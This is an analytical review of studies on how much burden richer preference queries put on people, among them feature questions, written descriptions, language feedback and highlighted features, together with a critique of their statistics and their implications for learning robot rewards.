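The paper reports no result for the first statement, on whether choosing the best mushroom was challenging. This is a serious omission in a study of effort, because it was the only statement about how hard the choice itself was. The researchers conclude that richer queries don't significantly increase effort, but their reported evidence concerns frustration, time and describing preferences.

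Running many tests also raises the chance that one of them is significant by luck. The paper reports eight tests, so a strict correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by eight, which gives about 0.006. Only the feature group's frustration result passes, narrowly, with a two-sided p-value of 0.0056.

### What 12 people per group can detect

A t-value depends on sample size, so an effect size better shows how large a difference is. For two groups of 12, multiplying t by √(1/12 + 1/12), or 0.41, gives the difference between the group means in standard deviations. In the next table, positive numbers mean a greater burden than in the comparison group, and the ranges are approximate.

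| Outcome | Group | Effect size | 95% range | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frustration | Feature | 1.25 | 0.38 to 2.13 | 0.006 |
| Frustration | Description | 0.36 | −0.45 to 1.16 | 0.39 |
| Difficulty of describing | Feature | 0.94 | 0.10 to 1.79 | 0.03 |
| Difficulty of describing | Description | 0.07 | −0.74 to 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Total time | Feature | 0.76 | −0.07 to 1.59 | 0.08 |
| Total time | Description | 0.10 | −0.70 to 0.90 | 0.81 |

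The best estimate is that descriptions made people more frustrated, by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues don't report the averages or standard deviations. If the standard deviation was 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, the description group was about half a point more frustrated and the feature group nearly two points. But the range around the description group's estimate runs from a clear decrease to an increase of 1.7 points, almost as large as the feature group's increase.

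With 12 people per group, a one-tailed test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 1.05 standard deviations. The difference must be 1.2 for a two-tailed test to have the same chance. If descriptions raise frustration by 0.36 standard deviations, a study of this size would find a significant increase only about one time in five. An 80% chance of detecting that increase would take roughly 95 people per group.

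The lack of a significant increase therefore doesn't show that there was no increase. Peng and colleagues wrote in an earlier workshop version that participants felt "equally able" to communicate their preferences accurately, but changed this to the more careful "no significant difference" in the published paper. In the introduction, they still claim that the study verifies that the richer queries don't significantly increase effort. To support a claim of equal burden, researchers would have to decide in advance how large an increase they could accept, then show that the whole range lies below it.

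### Why the longer query seemed less frustrating

According to the account of the study, the description group wrote descriptions "in addition to preferences over examples and features". That would add up to 240 answers, 30 of them typed, yet the group reported less frustration than people who gave 210 answers and typed nothing. Either writing descriptions made the other questions less frustrating, or the group didn't answer a question about every feature.

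Other passages suggest that it didn't. In explaining the results, Peng and colleagues contrast describing the important features with "providing feedback on all features". They also note in a footnote that "non-pragmatic" feature queries can learn from a full set of feature labels, which may mean that the pragmatic ones didn't collect one. The appendix shows a sample reward function and four mushrooms but no question screens, so it doesn't settle the matter.

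The times support the same conclusion. Raghavan and colleagues' participants took 2.8 seconds to judge a word, and at that speed 180 feature questions would take 8.4 minutes. If those questions explain the feature group's extra time, that group's effect size of 0.76 corresponds to 8.4 minutes, and the description group's 0.10 corresponds to about one minute. Nobody could answer 180 more questions and type 30 descriptions in a minute. Even about 10 minutes, the top of the description group's range, would leave only three seconds per description after the feature questions.

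By a rough calculation, the description group probably answered far fewer feature questions than the feature group. People may have given a feature preference only for the features they had named, which would mean about 100 answers instead of 180, or the description may have replaced these questions altogether. Either would make the result less surprising, because a short description would be less frustrating than a long series of questions.

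Many of those questions were probably pointless too. Even if all six features matter, two random mushrooms have the same value on about two of them. With three relevant features, an average of four of the six feature questions have no better answer, and with one relevant feature, the average is 5.3. Over the whole session, that is roughly 113 of the 180 questions. The formulas allow only A or B as an answer to a feature question, so participants may have had to choose one even when, for example, both mushrooms smelled the same.

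An "equal" button might remove some of this frustration. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* allows such answers for both single features and overall choices, and weights the overall ties separately in the loss. Another remedy is to ask only about features that differ, which would cut the 180 questions by a third. In Peng and colleagues' setup, the program could do this without extra information from the person.

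It is also possible that the two groups differed by chance. Peng and colleagues compared each of them with the comparison group but report no test between them. One significant result and one non-significant result don't show that the two groups differ, since p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 could come from nearly equal averages. If all three groups varied by the same amount, subtracting the published t-values gives a rough test:

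3.07 − 0.87 = 2.20

This corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.04 for frustration. The same method gives 0.04 for the difficulty of describing preferences and 0.12 for time. So the description group was probably less frustrated than the feature group, but this is weak evidence from an unplanned comparison.

Rejected responses could also have affected the comparison. The researchers discarded low-effort work, such as blank responses or the same answer to every question, but don't report how much they discarded from each group. Frustrated people are more likely to give such answers, so discarding them could have removed the participants who disliked a query most.

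### Calculating a taste instead of having one

Participants could see the reward functions, so they had to look up and add numbers but did not have to work out what they wanted.

This probably made the descriptions easier. Someone with a list showing that only colour and smell count can copy those two words and reuse them for all five pairs that share the function. People with real preferences have to work out their reasons first, and may get them wrong.

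Giving participants the reward function also made it safer to use pragmatic inference, which treats unmentioned features as irrelevant. The function lists everything that matters, so a careful participant leaves out only irrelevant features. A diner, by contrast, may say a dish was better because of the sauce and not mention that it was hot, because most people would take that for granted.

The plain comparisons, though, were probably harder than usual. Most people can say at a glance which of two meals they would rather eat, but these participants sometimes had to add up six numbers for each mushroom. In the feature group, the single-feature questions covered steps of a sum that people were already doing. With real preferences, a choice might take two seconds and each feature question just as long, so the added burden would look much larger relative to the choice itself.

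A simple variation of the study would help separate these influences. Half the participants could judge pairs of things they already have views on, such as holiday flats or lunch menus, while the others judge the same pairs using a reward function. If descriptions are much more tiring for the people using their own preferences, the mushroom study underestimates the burden of descriptions.

### When preferences don't split into features

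Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always value features separately, and leave a full analysis of such cases to later work. Mushrooms are a good example, because real foragers recognise species, which are combinations of features. Suppose a forager knows four kinds and scores them as follows.

| | Round cap | Flat cap |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | 0 |
| Brown | 1 | 2 |

No weighted sum can reproduce this table. In any weighted sum, the scores on the two diagonals must have the same total, because each diagonal contains every colour and every shape once. Here the totals are 3 + 2 = 5 and 0 + 1 = 1.

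This forager can't give a good answer to a question such as "do you prefer red or brown?" because the preference depends on the cap. One of Cakmak and Thomaz's participants had the same trouble when a robot asked about pouring heights. Forcing an answer would add to the frustration, and the program couldn't rely on it.

Swapping can also turn a correct answer into a false one. Suppose the forager prefers the red round mushroom (3) to the brown flat one (2) and gives colour as the reason. The program swaps the caps and records that a red flat mushroom (0) beats a brown round one (1), which is the opposite of the forager's actual preference. A plain comparison would have recorded one true preference.

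Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing features that combine what people judge together. "Species" would work better than colour and shape for the forager, and "following distance for this speed" might work better than distance and speed for a driver. But someone has to know which combinations matter before the questions begin. The simulated mushroom rewards are all weighted sums, so they can't show how much accuracy the method loses when nobody knows the right combinations.

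### Work since 2024

Nobody seems to have repeated the 36-person comparison with a larger sample. Later projects have developed richer queries mainly to train better models. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the mushroom study. People watch two robot runs, name the qualities they want to judge, such as speed or carefulness, and say which run is better on each. There is no fixed list, so they can skip qualities they have no opinion about.

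Torne and colleagues also relax part of the assumption about features. People must still be able to judge each quality by itself, but the qualities no longer have to combine into a weighted sum. A single reward model takes the name of a quality as input and scores the run on it, so what it learns about "speed" can also apply to "fast". The robot then learns to aim for high scores on every quality at once.

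Across six tasks, including folding shorts and setting a table, this approach did 38 percentage points better than methods that learned from success alone or from plain comparisons. That figure measures the robots' performance, not the burden on the people answering. Torne and colleagues argue that an overall choice can be harder than judging each quality separately, because it is unclear which run to prefer when one is faster and the other safer. If they are right, asking about each quality could make each judgement easier, even though people must make more of them. The mushroom study couldn't test this, because its participants always had a reward function that specified how to weigh one feature against another.

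In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), a person chooses between two routes for an off-road robot and ticks reasons from a list of tags, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The loss also adds a term for the tags to the usual comparison loss, but the tags describe the preferred route as a whole. The model learns to predict which tags a person would tick. An unticked tag counts as evidence that the reason didn't apply, which is a mild form of pragmatic inference that needs no swapping.

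With 350 annotated pairs, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 77.5% of test runs, compared with 67.5% for a robot trained only on the task's own reward. This difference shows the value of human feedback as a whole, not of the tags alone. Nayak and colleagues also trained models with and without the tagged reasons, which is the right way to isolate their effect, but a fair judgement would also have to count the time people spend ticking the tags.

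Swapping features is harder with text than with mushrooms, as Peng and colleagues point out. A program can swap two colours in a table of features, but it can't move the toxicity of one answer into another. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a language model to make small edits that strengthen or weaken one property of an answer. The instructions forbid the model to correct mistakes, add facts or rewrite unrelated sentences, and the model can decline if no suitable local edit exists. Such edits could supply the extra pairs for pragmatic inference if they change only one property.

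A language model can also guess people's reasons without asking for them. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) describes answers along five dimensions: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. Each dimension has five options, such as clarity or conciseness for style. GPT-4o uses the two answers and the person's choice to infer which option in each dimension probably led to that choice. This adds no burden beyond the original comparison, but different reasons can lead to the same choice, so only the people who chose could say whether the guesses are right.

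## Stating preferences in words instead of comparing

In the mushroom study, people wrote descriptions as well as comparing mushrooms. But someone who can say what should change may not need to compare anything, which would matter most to people who find every extra answer tiring. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) tested this idea with ten adults with paralysis. Describing what they wanted took far less time than comparing pairs, but a questionnaire that asked about each setting directly was even faster.

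### Three ways to set up a kitchen robot

Participants watched videos of a wheeled robot that fetched objects in a kitchen and brought them to the user. They had to decide how fast it should move, how far away it should stay and how often it should notify them. Everyone used all three methods, in varying order.

| Method | What people did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Picked levels for the settings in seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
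| Free feedback | Watched the task in phases and said or typed what they thought | 6 min 16 s |
| Comparison | Chose between two configurations at a time | Stopped at 30 min |

People had finished about 41 of the 153 comparisons when the researchers stopped them after half an hour to prevent extreme fatigue. At that speed, one every 44 seconds, all 153 would have taken an hour and 52 minutes. The free feedback averaged 73 words and ranged from 4 to 226. Most people can say 73 words in about half a minute, so they probably spent most of the six minutes watching, thinking or typing slowly.

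On all six scales of the NASA-TLX, people reported less burden with free feedback than with comparisons. Free feedback also scored better than the questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand and perceived performance, even though it took two minutes longer. Its average ratings for effort and frustration were slightly higher than the questionnaire's. Shankar and colleagues attribute this to one person who gave free feedback right after the comparisons and was already exhausted. Without that person, both averages fall below the questionnaire's.

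The explanation is plausible, but other people may have had the same problem. The researchers ordered the methods with a Latin square, which puts each method first, second and third about equally often. With three methods and a single square, one method comes straight after the comparisons in two of the three orders, and the other never does. If free feedback was the one that followed the comparisons, most participants were tired when they gave it, and nobody went straight from the comparisons to the questionnaire. Using only the ratings that people gave before they did any comparisons would be a better check than dropping one person.

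Shankar and colleagues call the reduction in workload significant but report no statistical test. A reduction compared with half an hour of comparisons is easy to believe anyway, but with ten people, the small differences between free feedback and the questionnaire could be due to chance.

The questionnaire is a feature query, since its questions are about speed and distance rather than whole behaviours. It took a third less time than free feedback. The researchers accept that it was little burden in this study, but argue that someone must write a new questionnaire for every new ability or situation, while people can talk about anything. This is only partly convincing, because their program also needs a written list of settings, levels and task phases, and another program could generate a questionnaire from the same list. A better argument is that questionnaires get longer with every setting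 and situation, whereas "slow down whenever you're near me" covers many situations at once. With only three settings, this advantage was too small to save any time.

### From a remark to a rule

Turning the feedback into instructions for the robot took several steps.

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from Google, goes through the task phase by phase. It sorts the person's remarks and medical background into the categories of a clinical standard for occupational therapy. A complaint that the robot feels unsafe on the left side, for example, goes under values and beliefs.
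2. The model writes a default level for each setting, any exceptions, and a reason. The robot might keep a medium distance, but a large one when it approaches from the side.
3. It converts these rules into one decision tree per setting, which is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a level such as "slow".
4. The program repeats the whole process ten times. GPT-5.1, a model from OpenAI, scores the trees for structural faults, such as a branch that leads nowhere, and the program keeps the best set. If no set is perfect, a person has to review it.

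Two experts traced all 42 rules from the ten participants into the decision trees and found no errors. An error rate of up to about 7% would still be compatible with finding none in 42 rules. The check covers only the step from rule to tree, so it would not catch a rule that the person never meant.

Three occupational therapists rated whether the model's reasoning followed from the feedback, and whether the final rules were safe and matched what people had asked for. On a five-point scale, all three ratings were within one point of each other in 93.3% of cases for the reasoning and 90% for the final rules. These percentages measure how well the therapists agreed, not how often the rules were right. The therapists' criticisms were minor, such as that some clinical terms were misused and that the robot would not reduce its notifications as the user got used to it.

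Participants also reviewed their own rules and mostly found them appropriate. But they had nothing to compare the rules with, and people may approve of any sensible-looking setting. The researchers did not test the rules against the other two methods, partly because nobody had finished the comparisons. But the questionnaires were complete, so the researchers could have counted how often a person's tree gave the level that person had picked. Without such a test, the study is much better evidence about burden than about label quality.

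### Would fewer, better-chosen pairs be enough?

Few practical systems would ask about all 153 pairs, since active query selection could skip many of them. Shankar and colleagues argue that even active selection "still demands an unacceptable volume of interaction", but they cite no measurement with people like their participants.

They also argue that preferences can be circular, so that no answer can be inferred from the others. In their example, a user prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but dislikes robots that are both fast and silent because they are startling. These preferences aren't circular, because the user could consistently rank a fast, talkative robot first, then a slow, silent one, then a slow, talkative one, and a fast, silent one last. The example is a good reason to ask about combinations of settings, but not to ask about every pair.

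The number of comparisons a better method would need depends on how the 153 pairs arose, which the paper doesn't explain. Four of the seven situations could have had two three-level settings each, and the other three could have had one three-level setting each. The first four would then have nine configurations and 36 pairs each, and the other three would have three pairs each, for a total of 4 × 36 + 3 × 3 = 153. The table uses this breakdown and assumes that people make no mistakes.

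| What the program assumes | Comparisons | Time at 44 s each |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it asks about every pair | 153 | 1 h 52 min |
| Preferences are consistent, so a knockout finds the favourite | 38 | 28 min |
| People also value each setting separately | 22 | 16 min |
| They also want the same level in every situation | 6 | 4 min |

Comparisons would therefore take about as long as the questionnaire only if preferences carried over from one situation to the next. They may mostly have done so, since the language model produced about four rules per person for three settings, and there can't have been many exceptions. Real people make mistakes, which would add some comparisons, but shorter clips would make each one faster. On this rough estimate, a good active method might take 5 to 20 minutes. The gap between comparisons and free feedback is probably real, but much smaller than under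 the exhaustive version.

### How "move slower" becomes a direction

The paralysis study used language to set levels directly. Researchers at the University of Southern California and the University of California, Berkeley instead used short phrases such as "move slower" to train a reward model. They introduced the method in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) and extended it in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

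The program first has to learn what the phrases mean. It trains on pairs of robot movements, each with a phrase that describes how the second differs from the first. The phrase says nothing about which movement is better. One neural network turns each movement into a list of numbers, or a point in a feature space, and a language model turns each phrase into a direction in the same space. For movements at points a and b and a phrase with direction d, the loss is

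−ln(1 / (1 + exp(−d · (b − a))))

which is small when the phrase points from the first movement towards the second.

Suppose the space has only two dimensions, which happen to match speed and distance from a hot pan. The first movement, a, is at (0.6, 0.2), and the second, b, is slower, at (0.1, 0.3). The phrase "move slower" has the direction d = (−1, 0). The product d · (b − a) is 0.5, so the model gives a 62% chance that the phrase fits this pair. "Move faster" has the opposite direction and gets 38%.

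A user watches a movement at (0.6, 0.2) and says "move slower". The program adds the phrase to the movement and gets an imaginary movement at (−0.4, 0.2). It then trains the reward model as if the user had compared the two and picked the imaginary one. It also assumes that the user mentioned the most useful change, so the imaginary movement should be better than those that other phrases would have produced. If the reward is a weighted sum, the first assumption means the weight on speed is negative. The second means slowing down is worth more than, say, moving farther from the pan.

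The second assumption is a form of pragmatic inference and carries a similar risk. If the robot was already far from the pan, the user had no reason to mention distance. In a weighted sum, the starting point cancels out, so the program would rate distance as less important than speed in general. The researchers use a neural network for the reward, which can take the starting point into account, but it would have to learn to do so from a few dozen phrases at most.

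Ten people tried the method on a real robot arm that had to take a spoon off a hook without passing over a pan. They answered 20 questions with phrases and 20 by comparing two movements, and half started with each method. After every five questions, they rated the movement that scored highest under the reward model learned so far. Over the whole session, those ratings were significantly higher with phrases than with comparisons (p < 0.05).

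Phrases also scored 23.9% higher on average in the survey afterwards. The scored questions were about how quickly the robot adapted, whether people noticed it learning and how much they trusted it, so this figure does not measure burden. The evidence on burden comes from how long people took to answer and from three boxes they could tick for each method.

| People who found the method | Phrases | Comparisons |
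|---|---|---|
| Time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

People took 11.3% less time per question with phrases than with comparisons, including typing. They watched one movement per question instead of two, so thinking of and typing a phrase must have used up most of the time they saved. Hirota and colleagues expect speaking to be faster than typing. The time per question also varied more with phrases, partly because some people wrote long sentences. The difference in convenience is only two people and could easily be chance, but it fits the idea that pressing a button is easier than finding words.

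In another study with ten different people, the program either picked movements at random or used information gain to choose which ones to show. Using information gain raised the survey scores by 8.31%, but the ratings of the robot's movements did not differ significantly. There were only 32 movements and 20 questions, so both versions must have shown many of the same movements.

### Letting a model ask the questions

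Some people find it hard to describe what they want without help. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 asked people questions and could base each one on their earlier answers. It had to predict which articles they would read, when they thought it was acceptable to steal bread, and which strings of text they would accept as email addresses.

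The 388 participants were split into groups of about 20 to 30, and each group used one method on one topic. Some answered open questions, such as what hobbies they enjoyed and why. Others answered yes-or-no questions or judged examples that the model had made up. For comparison, some people wrote a paragraph about their preferences, and in the article task two groups labelled existing articles. Everyone had up to five minutes. GPT-4 then used their answers to predict how they would judge new cases.

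The researchers scored the model by the probability it gave to each person's actual answer. If it gave "yes" an 80% chance, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The researchers tracked this score minute by minute, so a method did better if the model learned early. They excluded the model's response time from the minutes counted, although people still had to wait through it.

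Yes-or-no questions gave better predictions than written paragraphs on all three topics, though not significantly for the stolen bread. In the article task, open questions did significantly better than labelling articles. Results for the other combinations were mixed. The model's questions beat the paragraphs in seven of ten settings by the minute-by-minute score. (Three kinds of question and three topics make nine settings, so the count of ten is unclear.)

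Participants rated mental demand from 1 to 7, using wording from the NASA-TLX. They generally found it less demanding to answer the model than to write a paragraph, especially when they only had to label examples or say yes or no. Li and colleagues also claim in the abstract that the questions took less effort than labelling. Their discussion of the results supports only the comparison with writing, and labelling was among the easier activities. So the open questions that taught the model most about people's reading habits were not clearly the easiest to answer.

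None of these groups compared pairs. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) added pairwise comparisons of news articles, with about 40 people per method and five minutes per person. GPT-4 first named ten features, such as whether an article discusses science. A separate program then used information gain to choose the most useful comparison, and GPT-4 put it into words. Each option had two of the ten features, which early tests suggested was a good balance between mental effort and information.

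The program learned more from comparisons chosen this way than from comparisons that GPT-4 chose by itself, but open questions worked far better than either. This is the closest available test of whether active selection can make comparisons as efficient as free language, and in this test it could not. The result may not apply to robots. One sentence about someone's hobbies can cover dozens of news topics, and a language model's training already covers how those topics are related. Its training is less helpful for interpreting a statement about how close a robot arm may come.

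### When words land on the wrong feature

A button press shows clearly which option a person chose, though not why. When the person states a preference in words, a program has to work out which feature they mean, which way it should change, and in what situations. Shankar and colleagues give the example "that scared me, it's too fast!" The person may want the robot to move more slowly everywhere, or only when it approaches them, or a warning before it moves might have been enough. If the program picks the wrong interpretation, it trains on an incorrect label for what the person prefers.

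In the two simulated tasks that Yang and colleagues used, the phrase pointed the right way for 84.9% and 82.9% of new pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Before they adjusted the language model to the task, the figures were 76.3% and 73.4%. Some of the remaining errors probably involved movements that hardly differed, but about one in six is a lot. Suppose a person asks for the right change 95% of the time and the program gets the direction right 84.9% of the time. The resulting label is correct when both are right or both are wrong:

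0.95 × 0.849 + 0.05 × 0.151 = 0.81

If the errors are random, each label gives roughly 0.3 bits of information about the direction, compared with 0.7 if the program interpreted every phrase correctly. People would have to give more than twice as many answers to provide the same information.

Matching errors may be worse than this, because they may be systematic. Someone who picks the wrong clip by accident will probably pick the right one next time, but a program may misinterpret "be gentle" every time. More answers will then increase the probability it assigns to the wrong preference.

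The robot studies did little to test unusual wording. The instructions for the spoon task included three suggested phrases, "move faster", "avoid the pan better" and "be more adept at picking up the spoon", one for each feature in the training data. Hirota and colleagues leave vague requests such as "Be careful around that stove" to future work. The program also can't handle requests about objects missing from its training data. To train it for the spoon task alone, the researchers collected 321 robot movements and prepared 496 sentences. The time per question doesn't include this work.

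People can also misstate their own preferences. One of Li and colleagues' participants wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". For email addresses, the model's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information, though this may have been chance. People also overestimated how much their paragraphs covered. In the article task, they rated coverage 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards.

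One remedy is to show people how the program has interpreted what they said. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), people watched a simulated farm worker and explained why its behaviour was or wasn't respectful. GPT-3.5 then guessed which features they were using and suggested others, and they replied to both. In a second task, people judged what a self-driving car should do in a moral dilemma. Across the two tasks, with 30 participants in all, this conversation improved accuracy by 9 to 12% over a version without the guesses. The improvement may come from catching misunderstandings, or from making people think harder about what they want. The conversation also takes extra time, so the researchers allowed only one round of guesses.

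## Pointing out features while people compare

A program that already has a list of features can point them out before people choose, so that people don't have to find or name them. People still pick the better of two examples, while a chart, a short instruction or a specially built scene directs their attention to the features. Experiments with robots suggest that this can make answers more consistent and sometimes less tiring to give. But pointing out a feature may also lead people to give it more weight than they otherwise would.

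### What people miss in a robot video

In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) first had 12 people compare videos of a robot arm moving one of six cans from a table to a bin. Each person judged 36 pairs, taking about 26 seconds per pair, then watched a recording of their session and explained what they had been thinking.

Several people worked out what they wanted only as they went along. One began by treating a knocked-over can as a serious failure because he assumed the robot couldn't pick it up again. After he saw the robot push a can over and grab it, he changed the priority he gave to collisions. Others couldn't judge whether a path was long because they didn't know the usual range of lengths. Another person missed a small collision between the can and the table.

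People also got bored. One called the work "incredibly tedious", and many kept asking how many pairs were left. Lyu and colleagues conclude that fatigue lowers label quality, but they base this on the interviews and did not compare the number of inconsistent answers early and late in the session.

The researchers drew up a list of 11 features from the interviews. In their main experiment, they later asked 21 people who had used an ordinary interface which of these features they had overlooked.

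| Feature | People who overlooked it, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Power usage | 18 |
| Contact force | 14 |
| Angle between can and gripper | 8 |
| Speed, smoothness of speed, grasp position | 7 each |
| Path length, time | 6 each |
| Distance from edges and table, smoothness of path | 2 each |
| Collisions | 0 |

Power usage and contact force top the list because people can't see them in a video, however carefully they watch. A figure for power usage gives people new information, whereas pointing out the angle of the can helps them notice something the video already shows.

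### Showing features beside the videos

The full FARPLS interface adds several aids to the two videos. Buttons mark moments such as a collision, the pick-up and the release. Clicking a button replays that moment, in both videos if it occurs in both. A chart shows how one feature varies across the whole collection and where the two videos fall.

The program chooses the feature for the chart with a z-score:

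z = (value for this clip − average over all clips) / standard deviation

For each clip, the chart shows the feature whose z-score is farthest from zero. In an invented example, paths average 1.0 metre with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a path of 1.3 metres has a z-score of 3. The charted feature is unusual for that clip, but it may not distinguish the clip from the other one. If the second path is 1.29 metres long, the chart draws attention to path length even though the two paths differ by only one centimetre. Charting the feature on which the two clips' z-scores differ most would avoid this.

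The program also starts with varied pairs, so people see the range of behaviour early. After the first 15 pairs, and then after every ten, it repeats an earlier pair. It praises people who give the same answer again and suggests a break to those who don't.

In the main experiment, 21 people used this interface and 21 others saw plain videos with a progress bar. Everyone judged 105 different pairs and 10 repeats.

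| Measure | Plain videos | FARPLS | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer to a repeated pair | 79% | 89% | 0.005 |
| Total time | 22.5 min | 31.3 min | 0.002 |
| Mental challenge (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 | 0.44 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 | 0.20 |
| Easy to establish criteria (1 to 7) | 4.67 | 5.62 | 0.02 |
| Boring (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 4.19 | 0.04 |

The four small p-values come from one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would roughly double them, and the difference in boredom would no longer be significant.

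People with the full interface spent 4.6 seconds longer on each pair, an increase of 39%. A rough calculation shows what that time bought. Suppose people pick the clip they really prefer with the same probability p on both occasions, and ignore ties. Their answers match when both are right or both are wrong:

chance of a match = p² + (1 − p)²

The 79% match rate with plain videos gives a p of 88%, and the 89% rate with FARPLS gives 94%. If both clips were equally likely to be the favourite, an answer carries about 0.47 bits with plain videos and 0.68 with FARPLS, which is 44% more. On this estimate, a program would learn about as much from an hour of work with either interface. FARPLS would mainly reduce the number of pairs needed, not the time people spend.

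The finding on mental challenge is limited evidence because it comes from one question, and with 21 people per group the study would probably miss a true increase of less than about one point. However, the average rating was lower with the full interface, and people who used it did not generally find the extra information overwhelming (3.1 out of 7) or distracting (2.8).

It's also unclear how much the charts and buttons contributed. Only the FARPLS group received praise and reminders to stay attentive, which could have made people try harder. The messages may even have taught people when to expect a repeated pair. Lyu and colleagues did not test the parts separately or train a reward model on the answers.

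### Asking about what the robot hasn't learned

Merker and colleagues choose which feature to point out based on what the robot still has to learn. Their robot first learns from demonstrations of tasks such as carrying a mug of coffee across a cluttered table. A teacher can't attend to everything at once, and may keep the mug upright without noticing how close it comes to a laptop.

1. It uses the variance in the demonstrations to find features that the teacher neglected. (This step comes from the group's earlier work. Presumably a feature that the teacher controls stays fairly steady, while a neglected one varies.)
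2. GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, judges ten times whether each feature is relevant to the task. If most of its answers say no, the robot treats the feature as irrelevant.
3. The robot builds an informed prior, which is its belief about the weights before it asks any questions.
4. It picks pairs by information gain and tells the person which feature to focus on.

The informed prior treats the three kinds of feature differently.

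| Feature | Starting estimate of its weight | Confidence in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Taken from the demonstrations | As high as the demonstrations support |
| Neglected | Zero | None, so the belief is flat |
| Irrelevant | Zero | Higher the more often the language model said "irrelevant" |

Without this correction, the robot could mistake the teacher's neglect of a feature for a preference. If the mug happened to pass near the laptop in most demonstrations, the robot would start by believing that the teacher wanted it there, and people would have to use their first answers to correct this. A flat belief leaves the robot most uncertain about the neglected feature, so choosing pairs for information gain favors those that differ in that feature.

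To account for the instruction to focus, the researchers give the Bradley-Terry formula a separate rationality coefficient for every feature:

P(A) = exp(Σ βᵢwᵢfᵢ(A)) / (exp(Σ βᵢwᵢfᵢ(A)) + exp(Σ βᵢwᵢfᵢ(B)))

The sum runs over all the features. If the robot gives no instruction, every βᵢ has the same value. If it gives one, the neglected features keep that value and the others get zero, as though the person couldn't see them.

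Suppose path A stays 0.5 farther from the laptop, while path B stays 0.4 farther from the user. The user gives both distances a weight of 1, and β is 4. Path A is better by 0.1 overall, so the user picks it 60% of the time. When the robot asks the user to focus on the distance to people, the formula no longer includes the distance to the laptop. Path B is now better by 0.4, so the chance of picking A falls to 17%.

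The instruction is therefore meant to change the answer, and the robot accounts for this by treating "B" as evidence about only one weight. This causes a problem when a user hears the instruction but still weighs everything and picks A, because the robot will then infer that the user likes it to come close.

In simulations with 20 combinations of task and neglected features, the informed prior gave 13.0% better results than ordinary active selection after five questions, and 11.3% better after ten. Explanations helped at first, but when the teacher had neglected only one feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. Like the feature answers about mushrooms, focused answers don't show how much one feature matters compared with another. The method limits the total size of the weights, so as one grows, the rest shrink. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's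 focus as the robot learns, but haven't tested this.

### Less work, and a smaller question

The researchers then tested the informed prior and the explanations in a two-by-two design with 12 people. Each person answered 20 questions under each of the four combinations. Participants had four objectives for the robot: an upright mug, a path close to the table, plenty of distance from the laptop and plenty of distance from the person. A simulated teacher had supplied demonstrations that neglected one of the last two.

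The informed prior and the explanations each improved reward recovery (p < 0.001 for both). Reward recovery is how well the paths favoured by the learned model score under the true reward. The two helped by about the same amount, and the gain from using them together was greater than the sum of their separate gains (p = 0.002).

Only the explanations reduced workload, however. The table shows average raw NASA-TLX scores, from 0 to 100.

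| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prior | 24.7 | 17.6 |
| Informed prior | 25.1 | 17.2 |

Adding two sentences before each set of ten questions cut the reported workload by about 30% (F(1,11) = 16.37, p = 0.002). People also found the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and understood their purpose better (p = 0.03).

Even so, the rankings of the four versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.23). The two with explanations had better average ranks, 2.1 and 2.2 compared with 2.8 and 3.0, so a larger study might find a preference. But some people felt constrained. One liked balancing the features, and another wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the rest. The second person may well have kept weighing all the features, in which case the robot's formula was wrong for them.

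The lower workload makes sense because someone who follows the explanation compares two distances instead of balancing four objectives. Comparing the distances is close to answering a feature preference question. Peng and colleagues found that such questions increased frustration in the mushroom study, but their participants answered six for every pair in addition to making the overall choice. Merker and colleagues asked for only one answer per pair.

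They also compared these workload scores with existing data from 12 other people, who had corrected a robot by moving its arm by hand (a kinesthetic demonstration) after an explanation of what it had missed. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for answering comparison questions and 31.7 for moving the arm (p = 0.002). Overall workload averaged 17.4 and 24.2, not a significant difference (p = 0.21). Physical demand accounts for about two thirds of that gap, and without it the scores are 20.1 and 22.7. So answering questions took less physical effort, but there is little sign that it was mentally easier. The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, so even the physical result is a little less certain than its p-value suggests.

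### A hundred questions about one feature

In *Context Matters* (also titled *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features*), Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) ask people 100 questions in a row about one named feature. They want the robot to learn how a feature's importance changes with the situation. For example, distance from a stove matters when the stove is hot, but much less when it is cold.

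In each question, people compare two states of the robot and its surroundings and say which better respects a feature, such as distance from the stove. If the robot's hand is close to a hot stove in one state and equally close to a cold stove in the other, most people would pick the state with the cold stove. If both stoves are off, they can call the states equal. The program uses the answers to learn a calibrated feature, a version of the distance that rises steeply near a hot stove and stays flat around a cold one. It then learns the weights from ordinary comparisons.

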